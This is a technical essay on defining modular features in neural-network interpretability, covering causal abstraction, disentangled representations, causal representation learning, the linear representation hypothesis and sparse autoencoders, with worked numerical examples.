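Under Geiger and colleagues' definition, variables are modular features if a bijective translation gives access to them and the operations that set them form an intervention algebra. Individual neurons qualify under a translation that changes nothing. Directions at right angles to one another also qualify, as do whole components such as attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words.

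### The case for leaving the units open

Geiger and colleagues deliberately chose a definition broad enough to admit neurons, directions and larger components, because researchers disagree about which of these to use when analysing a network. The definition also does not assume the linear representation hypothesis, which Geiger and colleagues consider too restrictive. Rotations will be sufficient if the hypothesis is correct, but otherwise researchers will need non-linear translations for some features.

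They want the choice of units to be an empirical hypothesis that experiments can refute. Whether a set of features is useful then depends on how well it predicts the effects of interventions, not on whether it has an approved form.

A broad definition also makes different methods comparable. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which hidden states vary most, and these directions are the coordinates of a translation. A linear probe is a simple model trained to predict a concept from a hidden state. We can turn it into a translation by taking the directions it uses as some of the new coordinates and the directions it ignores as the rest. The probe's success does not prove that the network uses the concept, but interchange interventions can test whether the directions the probe uses affect the output as the concept should. DAS learns its coordinates from such interventions.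 The same test therefore applies to all three methods, and approximately to sparse autoencoders, because they do not reconstruct hidden states perfectly.

This division of labour is reasonable, provided that experiments can fill their role. An experiment needs a prediction about the output, which has to come from a high-level algorithm because the laws alone don't provide one. An example with two neurons shows how much the laws leave open.

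### Many ways to set one sum

Suppose a hidden state consists of two neurons with values h = (3, 1). Let s be their sum, h1 + h2, and d their difference, h1 − h2, so that s = 4 and d = 2. The map from h to (s, d) is invertible, because h1 = (s + d)/2 and h2 = (s − d)/2.

Setting s to 10 and leaving d at 2 gives (6, 4). If we then set d to 0, we get (5, 5). In the other order, setting d to 0 first gives (2, 2), and then setting s to 10 also gives (5, 5). If we set s twice, only the later value matters. So s and d obey both laws.

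We can also replace d with e = d + s². This map is also invertible, since d = e − s². In the state (3, 1), e is 2 + 16 = 18. To set s to 10 and leave e at 18, we need d = 18 − 100 = −82, which gives the state (−36, 46). Its sum is 10, but the state is very different from (6, 4).

The laws still hold. If we set e to 0 after setting s to 10, d must be −100, so the state is (−45, 55). If we set e to 0 first, the state is (−6, 10), and setting s to 10 then gives (−45, 55) again.

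The variable s is the same function of the neurons in both cases, but we hold a different variable fixed when we set s. We could also hold h2 fixed and change only h1, which would give (9, 1).

| Variable held fixed | Its value at (3, 1) | State after setting s to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| d = h1 − h2 | 2 | (6, 4) |
| h2 | 1 | (9, 1) |
| e = d + s² | 18 | (−36, 46) |

We can reach any state whose neurons add up to 10 by choosing a suitable variable to hold fixed. To reach (0, 10), for example, we hold h2 − 1.5s at its current value of −5. The laws guarantee that s will be 10 after the intervention, but they don't determine the rest of the network's state. DAS removes this choice by using only orthogonal directions. With two neurons, if s is one coordinate, the other has to be d, up to scale.

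Total cholesterol poses the same problem in medicine. It includes both LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which is associated with a lower risk, so the effect of changing total cholesterol depends on which component changes. Dong proposes in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that an intervention is well defined only if the effect of interest is well defined and the intervention is a suitable means of identifying it. By this standard, "set s to 10" is incomplete. A translation completes it by specifying the other coordinates, but the definition of modular features gives no reason to prefer one set of coordinates to another.

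Interchange interventions don't remove the problem. If the source state is (7, 3), its sum is 10, so 10 is a value that s actually takes. Copying this value into the base state (3, 1) while holding e fixed still gives (−36, 46). If the neurons were ReLUs, no input could produce a value of −36.

Experiments can distinguish these choices only once we have an algorithm to test. Suppose the network's output is h1 − h2, and the hypothesis is that changing s does not affect it. When we set s to 10 and hold d fixed, the output stays at 2, as predicted. When we hold e fixed instead, the output changes to −82, so we would reject s and e as this algorithm's variables. But a different algorithm, in which the output is e − s², correctly predicts this result, since 18 − 100 = −82.

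Such an algorithm always exists. Geiger and colleagues prove that, for any translation, the translated model matches the original under all the corresponding interventions. So an odd choice of features exactly matches an equally odd algorithm, and the experiment can only test the two together. We may well prefer the simpler algorithm, but the laws don't imply that preference.

### Why every invertible recoding obeys the laws

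The reason is short. Setting a new coordinate takes three steps: apply τ, overwrite the coordinate, and apply τ⁻¹. When we set two coordinates one after the other, the τ⁻¹ at the end of one operation meets the τ at the start of the next, and they cancel:

τ, overwrite, τ⁻¹, τ, overwrite, τ⁻¹ = τ, overwrite, overwrite, τ⁻¹.

Only the two overwrites remain in the middle, and overwriting coordinates obeys both laws whatever the coordinates mean. The argument assumes only that τ is invertible, so it applies equally to a trained network and to one with random weights.

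The laws still exclude some operations, such as reversing a mechanism or adding a fixed amount, as well as sets of operations that are incompatible with each other. Suppose we set both s and d by changing only h1. From (3, 1), setting s to 10 gives (9, 1), and then setting d to 0 gives (1, 1). In the other order, the final state is (9, 1). The order matters, so these operations do not form an intervention algebra.

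The quantities s, d and h1 also cannot all be separate features. If their interventions commuted, setting s to 10, d to 0 and h1 to 7 in any order would leave all three at those values. But s = 10 and d = 0 make h1 equal to 5. We can fix both cases by choosing an invertible set of coordinates and using the operations that go with it.

The definition doesn't even fix the number of features. A bijective translation need not be continuous, and Georg Cantor proved in the 1870s that the points of a line can be matched one to one with the points of a plane. A single real-valued neuron can therefore be translated into two real-valued variables that we can set separately. This recoding satisfies the laws as well as a rotation does, though nobody expects a network to use it.

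### The recarved circuit

The recoding from s and d to s and e looks artificial because we made it up. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues find a similar situation in the hierarchical equality circuit. Citing Janzing and Mejia, they point out that we can describe one system with different sets of variables, depending on which operations we treat as primitive. Their example is the circuit with D1 and D2, in which D2 already holds the final answer and C copies it.

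The translation leaves B1 equal to D1 and makes B2 equal to 1 if D1 and D2 agree. The formula for translated mechanisms then recovers the original circuit. B1 still depends on whether the first pair matches. D2 agrees with D1 exactly when the second pair matches, so B2 now computes whether the second pair matches. Since D2 is 1 exactly when B1 and B2 agree, C compares B1 with B2.

This circuit also shows why the operations must depend on the current mechanisms. Holding B1 at 0 in the unmodified circuit amounts to fixing D1 at 0 and making D2 equal to 1 if the second pair differs. Holding B2 at 0 amounts to leaving D1 unchanged and making D2 equal to 1 if the first pair differs. We might try to treat these changes as soft interventions, which replace mechanisms with fixed new ones.

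In the input (1,1,1,0), only the first pair matches. With B1 and B2 both held at 0, the original circuit outputs 1 because the two agree. If we use the fixed replacements and set B1 first, the later replacement for B2 makes D2 depend on the first pair, which matches, so the output is 0. If we set B2 first, D2 ends up depending on the second pair, which differs, so the output is 1. The two interventions therefore do not commute.

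The proper operations compute the new mechanisms from the current ones. Holding B1 at 0 fixes D1 at 0 and makes D2 equal to 1 if the current mechanisms of D1 and D2 disagree. Holding B2 at 0 makes D2 the opposite of D1's current mechanism. Applying the two operations in either order now leaves D1 at 0 and D2 at 1, and the output is 1.

| Order | Output with fixed replacements | Output with mechanisms computed from the current ones |
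|---|---|---|
| B1 = 0, then B2 = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B2 = 0, then B1 = 0 | 1 | 1 |

Geiger and colleagues mention this complication in a note and say that it matters for obtaining an intervention algebra. The laws rule out the simpler way of setting B1 and B2, but not B1 and B2 themselves.

The example also raises the question of where B1 is in the circuit. According to Geiger and colleagues, the circuit does not represent "the two shapes are the same" in a set of states alone, and we have to consider the operations that make the circuit represent it. The two-neuron example suggests, more exactly, that a set of states tells us how to read a feature but not how to set it. B1 is easy to read, because it is 1 exactly when D1 is 1. Setting it is harder, because changing D1 alone also changes B2. An operation that sets B1 and preserves B2 therefore usually has to change D2 as well.

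A stricter notion of abstraction would still admit the recarved circuit. Lorenz and Tull define one that requires every mechanism of the high-level model, not only the result of every intervention, to correspond to some arrangement of low-level mechanisms. They leave open how often typical examples meet this condition. The recarved circuit meets it after translation, because the translated circuit has exactly the same mechanisms as the original. Any stricter condition that applies only after translation will also admit the recarved circuit.

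The alternative is to restrict the translations. Geiger and colleagues define what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm relative to a class of permitted translations, such as only linear functions or all invertible ones. They acknowledge that the operations behind a translation may be unnatural or complex. But these operations are guaranteed to form an intervention algebra, which they see as an advantage because anyone who uses them to control a network can change one variable without changing the others. They also discuss a theorem by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that, under mild conditions, a network implements every algorithm for its task if all invertible translations are allowed.

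The guarantee is useful for control, but it means that we cannot use modularity to choose between B1 and B2 and D1 and D2, or between s and d and s and e, when deciding what a network's parts are. The feature e seems strange only because we started with s and d. If we start with s and e, d needs a squared term, since d = e − s².

*Green and grue causal variables* compares the choice of variables in a causal model to Nelson Goodman's example of "grue", an invented colour word for things that are green before a certain date and blue afterwards. A speaker who grew up with "grue" would need a date to define "green". Peter Spirtes had shown in 2007 that two different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well, which suggests that there is no single correct set. The article extends his result to linear structural equation models and examines whether the possibility of intervening,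 or a preference for simpler systems, could help to choose between sets. In a neural network, a researcher can intervene on either set, so the possibility of intervening is little help in choosing between them. The choice then has to rest on simplicity or some further fact about how the features behave.

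## Modular features defined by symmetries and independent factors

In research on disentangled representations, whether features are modular depends on what they represent, and not only on how operations on the network combine. For example, a picture of a ball depends on the ball's position and colour. Either can change without the other, although changing either one alters many pixels. Researchers call these separate sources of change "factors of variation", and a representation is disentangled if a separate part of it represents each factor.

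### Symmetries and the parts they change

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) state the idea in terms of groups in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*. A group is a set of operations, such as moves on a board, that meets four conditions. Performing one operation after another has the same effect as some single operation in the set. How we bracket a longer sequence of operations doesn't change the result. The set includes an operation that does nothing, and every operation has an inverse in the set that undoes it, as a step left undoes a step right. The order of two operations may matter.

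A group acts on a collection of states if each operation g turns each state w into a definite state, written g·w, in a way that respects how the operations combine. One group can act on several things. "One step right" changes an object's position, and it can also act on a network's hidden state if that state changes in a corresponding way. If f(w) is the network's hidden state when the world is in state w, the requirement is

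f(g·w) = g·f(w).

Changing the world and then running the network must give the same hidden state as transforming the old hidden state directly.

Now suppose that the group splits into subgroups G1 and G2. This means that operations from different subgroups commute and that every operation in the group combines exactly one operation from each. The representation is disentangled with respect to this split if the hidden state has parts Z1 and Z2 for which

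(g1, g2)·(z1, z2) = (g1·z1, g2·z2).

So G1 changes only Z1, and the way it changes Z1 doesn't depend on Z2. The definition extends to any number of subgroups. When the hidden state is a vector, its parts are subspaces, which can have several dimensions and need not correspond to individual neurons. The tilted network therefore qualifies as modular. Changing whether the first pair matches alters both U and V, but it always moves the state along the same line, and changing whether the second pair matches moves it along a different line.

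Higgins and colleagues use the example of a small world where an object moves on a grid and changes colour around a colour wheel. An object that leaves the grid at one edge reappears at the opposite edge. The group splits into horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes. They trained an existing image model, CCI-VAE, on pictures of this world, and three of its internal coordinates were roughly proportional to horizontal position, vertical position and colour. The match is approximate because a coordinate on a straight line doesn't return to its starting value when the object goes all the way round.

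A better code puts each factor on a circle. With 12 horizontal positions, position x becomes an angle of 30x degrees, and the code stores the angle's cosine and sine. One step right rotates this pair by 30 degrees, whatever the starting position, and leaves the other four numbers unchanged. Because a rotation is a linear operation, Higgins and colleagues call this a linear disentangled representation.

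Rotations in space do not split into independent rotations about three axes, because the order of the turns matters. For example, a quarter turn about the east–west axis tips an upward-pointing arrow to the south, and a quarter turn about the north–south axis then leaves it there, because it lies along that axis. In the other order, the turn about the north–south axis tips the arrow to the east, and the turn about the east–west axis leaves it pointing east. The definition therefore assigns all rotations to a single part of the representation, though orientation and colour can still have separate parts.

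The symmetry-based definition may be stricter than researchers want. A network could store an aircraft's orientation as heading, pitch and roll, and a researcher could overwrite any one of these numbers without changing the other two. The three numbers are therefore separate features under Geiger and colleagues' definition, but not under the symmetry-based one, because turning the aircraft about a fixed horizontal axis usually changes more than one of them.

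### Undoing and overwriting

Both definitions require operations on different parts to commute, but they differ on what happens when we operate on the same part twice. Two steps right move an object twice as far as one, and two steps left bring it back. If we set a variable twice, only the later value remains, and no further operation can recover the earlier one. Setting a variable to the same value twice is therefore the same as setting it once, so x ∘ x = x. In a group, applying the inverse of x to both sides shows that x does nothing, so a group can't obey this law unless its only operation is doing nothing.

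Adding a fixed vector to a hidden state is therefore a valid group operation, because subtracting the vector undoes it, but it doesn't work as a way to set a feature. The same is true of flipping a bit.

Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, show that operations can commute without having inverses. Suppose that each part of a system has its own operations, a way to combine them, and an operation that does nothing. Performing m on one part and n on another together then has the same result as performing them one after the other, in either order, with the do-nothing operation applied to the other part at each step. Overwriting meets these conditions if doing nothing is included as an operation, so overwriting and the symmetries are two cases of the same structure.

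Every disentangled representation also provides variables that a researcher can overwrite, because setting the separate parts of a state always obeys the two laws of intervention algebras. But variables that can be overwritten under these laws don't always form a disentangled representation, as the aircraft example shows.

### One group, several splits

The two-neuron example left open what to hold fixed when we set the sum s. We can use symmetries to decide. Suppose that some transformations of the world change s without changing the difference d, and others change d without changing s. Then s and d are separate features, but s and e = d + s² are not, because changing s while d stays fixed also changes e.

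But this answer depends on how we split the group, since a group can split in more than one way. In the hierarchical equality task, one operation changes whether the first pair matches, another changes whether the second pair matches, and a third changes both. Together with the operation that does nothing, they form a group of four.

| What changes | B1 | B2 | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | flips | same | flips | flips |
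| Second pair | same | flips | same | flips |
| Both pairs | flips | flips | flips | same |

If we split this group into changes to the first pair and changes to the second pair, B1 and B2 are disentangled but D1 and D2 are not. We can equally well split it into changes to both pairs and changes to the second pair, since changing the first pair is the same as changing both pairs and then changing the second. With this split, D1 and D2 are disentangled instead of B1 and B2.

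Higgins and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They point out that a group may split into subgroups that mix position with colour, and they assume that the structure of the world makes one split natural. An agent might discover that split by acting in the world, they suggest, but they leave the question to later work. A split can also be needlessly fine. On a cycle of six positions, moves of three steps change whether the position is odd or even but not its remainder after division by three, and moves of two steps do the opposite. (The paper's own example is a cycle of four, which doesn't split in this way.)

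The equation f(g·w) = g·f(w) excludes very little by itself. If different states of the world always produce different hidden states, we can define g·f(w) as f(g·w), and any network satisfies the equation, trained or not. When we split the group by first and second pair, D1 and D2 fail the definition only because it requires the parts to be subspaces. If we allowed any invertible recoding, we could recover B1 and B2 from D1 and D2 and call the representation disentangled. The definition therefore depends on restricting the parts to subspaces as well as on choosing a natural split.

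### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

*Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss* (Ridgeway and Mozer, 2018) uses "modularity" in a narrower sense. A code is modular if each dimension carries information about at most one factor. It is compact if each factor is associated with one or a few dimensions, and explicit if a simple calculation, such as a weighted sum, recovers the value of each factor.

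Ridgeway and Mozer define a disentangled code by its modularity and explicitness, and drop compactness as a requirement. If a code stores an object's orientation as one angle, 359 degrees and 1 degree are far apart, although the object looks almost the same in both positions. Storing the angle's sine and cosine instead puts the two close together but takes an extra dimension. Higgins and colleagues also let one factor occupy several dimensions, but they don't require that it be recoverable by a linear calculation.

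To score the modularity of a dimension, Ridgeway and Mozer estimate its mutual information with each factor, which is the amount that knowing one tells us about the other. If θ is the largest of these values and there are N factors, the score is

1 − (sum of the squares of the other values) ÷ (θ²(N − 1)).

For example, a dimension with 0.8 bits of information about one factor and 0.2 about another scores 1 − 0.04/0.64 = 0.94. A dimension that is equally informative about every factor scores 0.

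A code can score high on modularity by leaving out information. Ridgeway and Mozer tested β-VAE, a method that learns codes from unlabelled images, on pictures of video-game characters that vary in hair, weapon and five other attributes. As they raised β, a setting that limits how much information the code holds, modularity improved and explicitness got worse.

The score can also mislead because it measures information about each factor separately. In the circuit with D1 and D2, changing either B1 or B2 flips D2, but knowing D2 alone leaves each factor equally likely to be 0 or 1. D2 therefore carries no information about either factor separately, and its score is 0 divided by 0.

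Zhang and Sugiyama avoid this by defining modularity through dependence. They compare definitions using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how functions and similar maps combine. Let m be the function from the factors to the code. The code is modular if each part of m depends only on its own factor. To test this, we hold that factor fixed, vary the others and check that the part stays the same. D2 fails this test. The code is explicit if some function h, not necessarily linear, recovers all the factors from it, so that h(m(y)) = y.

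Neither property is enough alone, as these codes for two real-valued factors a and b show.

| Code (part 1; part 2) | Modular | Explicit | Each factor recoverable from its own part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0; 0 | yes | no | no |
| 0.94a + 0.34b; −0.34a + 0.94b | no | yes | no |
| (a, b); (a, b) | no | yes | yes |
| a³; 2b | yes | yes | yes |

Zhang and Sugiyama prove that if a code is modular and explicit, each factor can be recovered from its own part of the code. The other parts don't depend on that factor, so its own part must contain all the code's information about it.

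Zhang and Sugiyama then apply the same definition to sets with operations. Higgins and colleagues' definition is a special case that corresponds to modularity without explicitness. A network whose hidden state never changes therefore satisfies it, with each symmetry having no effect on the hidden state. Zhang and Sugiyama suggest ruling this out by requiring different operations to have different effects on the hidden state, or by requiring explicitness directly.

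The comparison assumes that we know in advance how the code divides into parts. The tilted code in the table fails only because we took the two neurons as its parts, and a rotation would make it modular. We can use these definitions to check whether a proposed division is right for a known set of factors, but not to find the division or the factors.

### Why data alone cannot single out the factors

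Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the factors cannot, in general, be found from unlabelled data alone, however much there is. For any two or more statistically independent continuous factors, there are infinitely many invertible ways to turn them into new factors that have exactly the same joint distribution, even though every new factor depends on every old one.

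The proof constructs these new factors. Suppose an object's position and brightness are independent and each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. We convert each value to the point at the same percentile of a standard bell curve. Because the two values are independent, the resulting points form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. We then rotate the cloud by 45 degrees and convert the results back to percentiles.

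For example, a position of 0.84 and a brightness of 0.5 become 1 and 0 on the bell curves. The rotation turns these into two values of 0.71, and converting back gives two new factors of 0.76. If the position falls to 0.5 while the brightness stays the same, both new factors fall to 0.5.

For example, one program might draw a position and a brightness at random and render a picture from them. Another might draw the new factors at random, convert them into a position and a brightness, and then render the picture. Both programs produce any given picture with the same probability, so no method that uses only the pictures can determine which program made them. But a representation that is disentangled for one program is entangled for the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that even infinite data would not resolve this ambiguity.

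The theorem covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also doesn't show that learning methods always fail, because a method may happen to be biased towards the factors that people recognise. But its success then depends on assumptions that suit the data, and those assumptions can't come from the data alone.

Their experiments suggest that the methods of the time didn't have reliable assumptions of this kind. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods, and scored how well each model separated the known factors. The choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variation in scores. Including regularisation strength (how hard the method pushes towards separated codes) raised this to 59 per cent, and the rest came from the random seed. When they chose settings using one measure and dataset,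 then tested them on a different measure and dataset, the result was at least as good as a randomly chosen model only 54.9 per cent of the time.

The same limit applies to interpretability methods that use only the distribution of a network's hidden states. These methods need some assumption about what features are like. For example, sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that only a few features are active at once. Linearity can also help. Locatello and colleagues note that independent factors can be recovered from a linear mixture if they aren't normally distributed, but that there is generally no such result for non-linear mixtures.

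### What interventions can recover

Interventions provide information that passive data lacks. If we know that an intervention changed only one factor, we can reject the rotated factors, because several of them would change together. Researchers in causal representation learning study when such interventions are enough to identify the true factors. They assume that hidden variables Z form a causal model and that an unknown function g turns them into data, X = g(Z). They see data from before and after interventions on Z, but not Z itself.

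Nobody can recover such variables exactly. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes the usual standard, under which each learned variable is an invertible function of one true variable and the order of the variables is unknown. Recovering a position in feet instead of metres would meet this standard. A weaker standard requires only that each group, or block, of learned variables correspond to a group of true ones.

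In *Score-based Causal Representation Learning*, Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024) prove results for two kinds of g. In this literature, a hard intervention cuts a variable off from its causes but may give the variable a new random distribution instead of a constant value.

| Function g | Interventions on each variable | What can be recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | one soft | each variable, possibly mixed with its ancestors |
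| Linear | one hard | each variable separately |
| Any smooth invertible function | two different hard ones, plus data without interventions | each variable separately |

Soft interventions can leave a variable mixed with its ancestors, which are its direct and indirect causes. For example, suppose Z2 = Z1 + noise, and consider the false variable W = Z2 + Z1, which equals 2Z1 + noise. A soft intervention that changes Z2 to 3Z1 + noise changes W to 4Z1 + noise, which looks just like a soft intervention on W. A hard intervention makes Z2 independent of Z1, but W still depends on Z1, so we can reject W.

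For general functions, Varici and colleagues use the fact that an intervention changes only one mechanism. The logarithm of the hidden variables' joint probability density is a sum with one term per variable. Two hard interventions on Z2 replace the same term with different functions of Z2 alone, so the two log densities differ only by a function of Z2. In the wrong coordinates, this difference usually depends on several variables, so their algorithm looks for the coordinates in which such differences involve as few variables as possible.

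The algorithm doesn't need information about which experiments intervened on the same variable. This matters because, as *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves, knowing which single-variable interventions share a target is equivalent to knowing all the targets, apart from the order of the variables. For linear g, results summarised in *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) also allow interventions that change several unknown variables together. Hard interventions of this kind still separate the variables, while soft ones leave each variable mixed with its ancestors.

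*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) cites a 2023 theorem by Squires and others showing that, when both g and the causal model are linear, one hard intervention per variable is sufficient to recover the variables and, in the worst case, necessary. Natural variation can sometimes replace deliberate interventions. *TRACE* (2026) gives conditions for recovering variables that change over time from the way their mechanisms differ between settings. Under these conditions, each learned variable always rises or always falls as one true variable rises, though not necessarily in proportion to it.

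These theorems assume much of what interpretability researchers want to find out. They require interventions that act on the true variables, usually one at a time. A researcher can intervene on any part of a neural network but doesn't know which operations change a single true variable. Controlled changes to the input could serve as these interventions, but, as the circuit with D1 and D2 showed, they reveal what a hidden state encodes without showing what the rest of the network uses.

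According to *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), changes between settings can identify hidden variables only if the model also restricts how the mechanisms and the function g may change. The restriction can apply to the causal model. For example, one hard intervention per variable is enough for a general g if the hidden variables form a linear model with Gaussian noise. The restriction can also apply to g. In Varici and colleagues' theorems, assuming a linear g reduces the number of hard interventions needed per variable from two to one.

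## Definitions that admit only linear features

Linearity can simplify the search for features inside a network too. A definition of modular features could follow the linear representation hypothesis and admit only directions or linear subspaces. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) states the hypothesis as an equation:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M.

Here f(x) is the hidden state on input x, and each a is a fixed direction for one concept. Each z is a nonnegative number measuring how strongly that concept is present, and only a few are above zero on any input.

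*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) uses a looser version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which a concept such as grammatical gender can occupy a whole subspace and everything at right angles to that subspace is treated as unrelated to the concept. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Researchers also disagree about whether the hypothesis covers all features or only many of them. If it covers only many, a definition that admits only linear features will miss the rest.

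### What linearity rules out

Restricting features to linear ones rules out the strangest recodings. In the two-neuron example, the sum s and the difference d are weighted sums of the neurons, so they are still allowed, but e = d + s² is not. We can no longer turn D1 and D2 into B1 and B2, or split one neuron into two variables.

But it doesn't determine what to hold fixed, because we can pair s with either d or the second neuron, h2. DAS excludes h2 by using only directions at right angles to each other, but there are still many ways to choose them. A rotation of the 4,096-dimensional hidden state of Llama-3.1 8B has about 8.4 million free angles.

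Linear features are easy to test. A linear probe for a 4,096-dimensional hidden state needs only 4,096 weights and a constant, and a researcher can move the state along a direction by adding a vector to it. One reason to expect networks to use linear codes is that each neuron in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can measure the state along a direction in one step. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that language models regularly rescale their hidden states, which may favour codes that depend on direction rather than length. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) attributes linear codes partly to the bias of training towards some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

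Researchers have found directions for sentiment, gender, truthfulness and refusal, and interventions along them reliably change the corresponding behaviour. These successes support the claim that many features are linear, but they are weaker evidence about the rest, because researchers who look only for linear features won't find any other kind. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that a large share of earlier work assumes the hypothesis to justify linear tools.

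### Concepts that can vary separately

DAS's rule about right angles is also a problem because whether two directions satisfy it depends on the coordinates. A language model has a vector γ for each word in its vocabulary and turns the text so far into a hidden state λ. The probability that a word comes next is proportional to e^(λ·γ). If we stretch or tilt all the word vectors and compensate in the hidden states, every λ·γ stays the same, and so does every probability, but the angles between the word vectors can change.

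Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, use concepts to decide which angles matter. They start with concepts that have two contrasting values, such as male and female. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values gives a well-defined word. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because their combinations give "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". The choice between English and French is not separable from the choice between English and German, because a word can't switch to French and German at once.

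A direction represents a concept if moving the hidden state along it makes the concept more likely and does not change the probability of any causally separable concept. This requires modularity of the model's output, not of its internal variables.

Suppose the word vectors are king (0, 0), queen (1, 0), roi (1, 1) and reine (2, 1). Changing male to female always adds (1, 0), and changing English to French always adds (1, 1). Adding the gender difference (1, 0) to the hidden state multiplies the odds of "queen" against "king" by e, or about 2.7, but it does the same to the odds of "roi" against "king". Adding (1, −1) instead raises the odds of "queen" against "king" by the same factor without changing the odds of "roi" against "king", so changing gender alone requires a different direction from the one that reads it.

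We can remove the difference by rewriting each word vector (x, y) as (x − y, y). The four words then form a square, with gender along one side and language along the other. To keep the probabilities the same, we also have to rewrite each hidden state (p, q) as (p, p + q), which turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). We can now use the same direction to read and set gender. Park and colleagues call the corresponding way of measuring angles a causal inner product. It puts causally separable concepts at right angles, and they prove that it unites the directions that linear probes read with those that steer the model.

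Researchers can find such an inner product using the covariance matrix Σ of the word vectors, which describes how much the vectors vary in each direction. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains that the inner product of two word directions u and v is uᵀΣ⁻¹v. With our four words, the inner product of the gender and language directions is exactly 0.

But the result depends on the vocabulary. If we add two more words with the same vector as "king", the cosine of the angle becomes −0.25, even though the concepts are still just as separable. The covariance formula therefore relies on separable concepts also being roughly independent across the vocabulary.

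Park and colleagues report experiments on LLaMA-2 that support their account. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park and others extend it to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal, and estimate representations for more than 900 related concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes the evidence from both papers and argues that the right angles they report appear "practically everywhere", including where they should not.

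Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly orthogonal. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between them typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. We would expect a cosine near 0 for separable concepts, but also for directions unrelated to any concept. *When Language Representations Interact* treats values near 0 as a sign that concepts are approximately separable, but this inference is weak unless random directions give clearly different values.

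The definition also depends on pairs of words that differ in one concept. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that a concept such as truthfulness has no such pairs, and that one pair can illustrate several concepts.

### More features than dimensions

Under any inner product, a space of 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 mutually orthogonal directions. But many researchers think that language models represent far more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. If so, the features must share dimensions, and setting one of them can disturb the others.

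Take three directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another in a plane:

v1 = (1, 0), v2 = (−0.5, 0.87), v3 = (−0.5, −0.87).

The reading on a direction is the dot product of the state with that direction. Starting from (0, 0), we want to set the readings on v1 and v2 to 1, each by moving along its own direction. Moving along v1 takes us to (1, 0). The reading on v2 is now −0.5, so we have to move 1.5 along v2, which takes us to (0.25, 1.30). If we set the reading on v2 first and then the reading on v1, we end at (1, 0.87) instead.

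| Order | After the first step | After the second step | Final readings on v1 and v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1, then v2 | (1, 0) | (0.25, 1.30) | 0.25 and 1 |
| v2, then v1 | (−0.5, 0.87) | (1, 0.87) | 1 and 0.25 |

The second step partly undoes the first. The operations don't commute, so these features do not form an intervention algebra.

We could repair the operations for v1 and v2 by setting each reading with a move at right angles to the other direction. Setting both readings to 1 would then lead to (1, 1.73) in either order, but the reading on v3 there is −2. The three directions sum to zero, so the three readings always do too. No state gives all three the value 1, so no choice of operations can make all three readings separate features.

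Real networks may come closer to separateness, because directions in a large space can be nearly at right angles. Suppose the cosine between any two feature directions is at most 0.1 and three features are active, each with strength 1. The other active features can change the reading of an active feature by at most 0.2 and that of an inactive feature by at most 0.3, so we can still tell which features are active. With eleven active features, the error can reach 1, which is as large as the signal. This is why the hypothesis usually includes sparsity, the assumption that few features are active together.

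*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that, if sparsity holds, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if each feature must be linearly readable. It also shows that non-linear decoding can achieve more than linear decoding. So the claim that a network stores features along directions is separate from the claim that it can read them with a weighted sum.

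### Sparse autoencoders as approximate translations

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are designed to recover linear features from hidden states. An encoder turns a state into a much longer list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the state by adding up one direction for each number, scaled by that number. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises lists with many nonzero numbers.

In Geiger and colleagues' account, an SAE that reconstructs every state perfectly is a bijective translation, with the encoder as τ and the decoder as its inverse. No SAE does this in practice, so they treat SAEs as approximate transformations, which lack the exact guarantee. A researcher must then choose how to measure the mismatch, which interventions to test and how to average the results into a score. The features are modular only to the degree that this score is good.

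Perfect reconstruction wouldn't fully restore it. We can write every state in our plane in exactly one way as a weighted sum of v1, v2 and v3 where no weight is negative and at least one is zero. An encoder that finds these weights allows perfect reconstruction. For example, it encodes the state v1 + v2 as (1, 1, 0).

Setting the third number to 1 gives the code (1, 1, 1), which decodes to (0, 0) because the three directions cancel. The encoder gives that state the code (0, 0, 0), so setting the first number to 2 then gives the state (2, 0). If we make the two changes in the other order, the codes are (2, 1, 0) and then (2, 1, 1), which decodes to (1, 0).

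The two laws hold for a translation only because encoding a decoded code returns the original code. Perfect reconstruction guarantees only the reverse, that decoding an encoded input returns the original input. Here the encoder never produces the code (1, 1, 1), so decoding (1, 1, 1) and encoding the result gives a different code. The laws can still hold for interventions that lead only to codes the encoder produces, so SAE features may be separate over part of their range.

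### Features that need several dimensions

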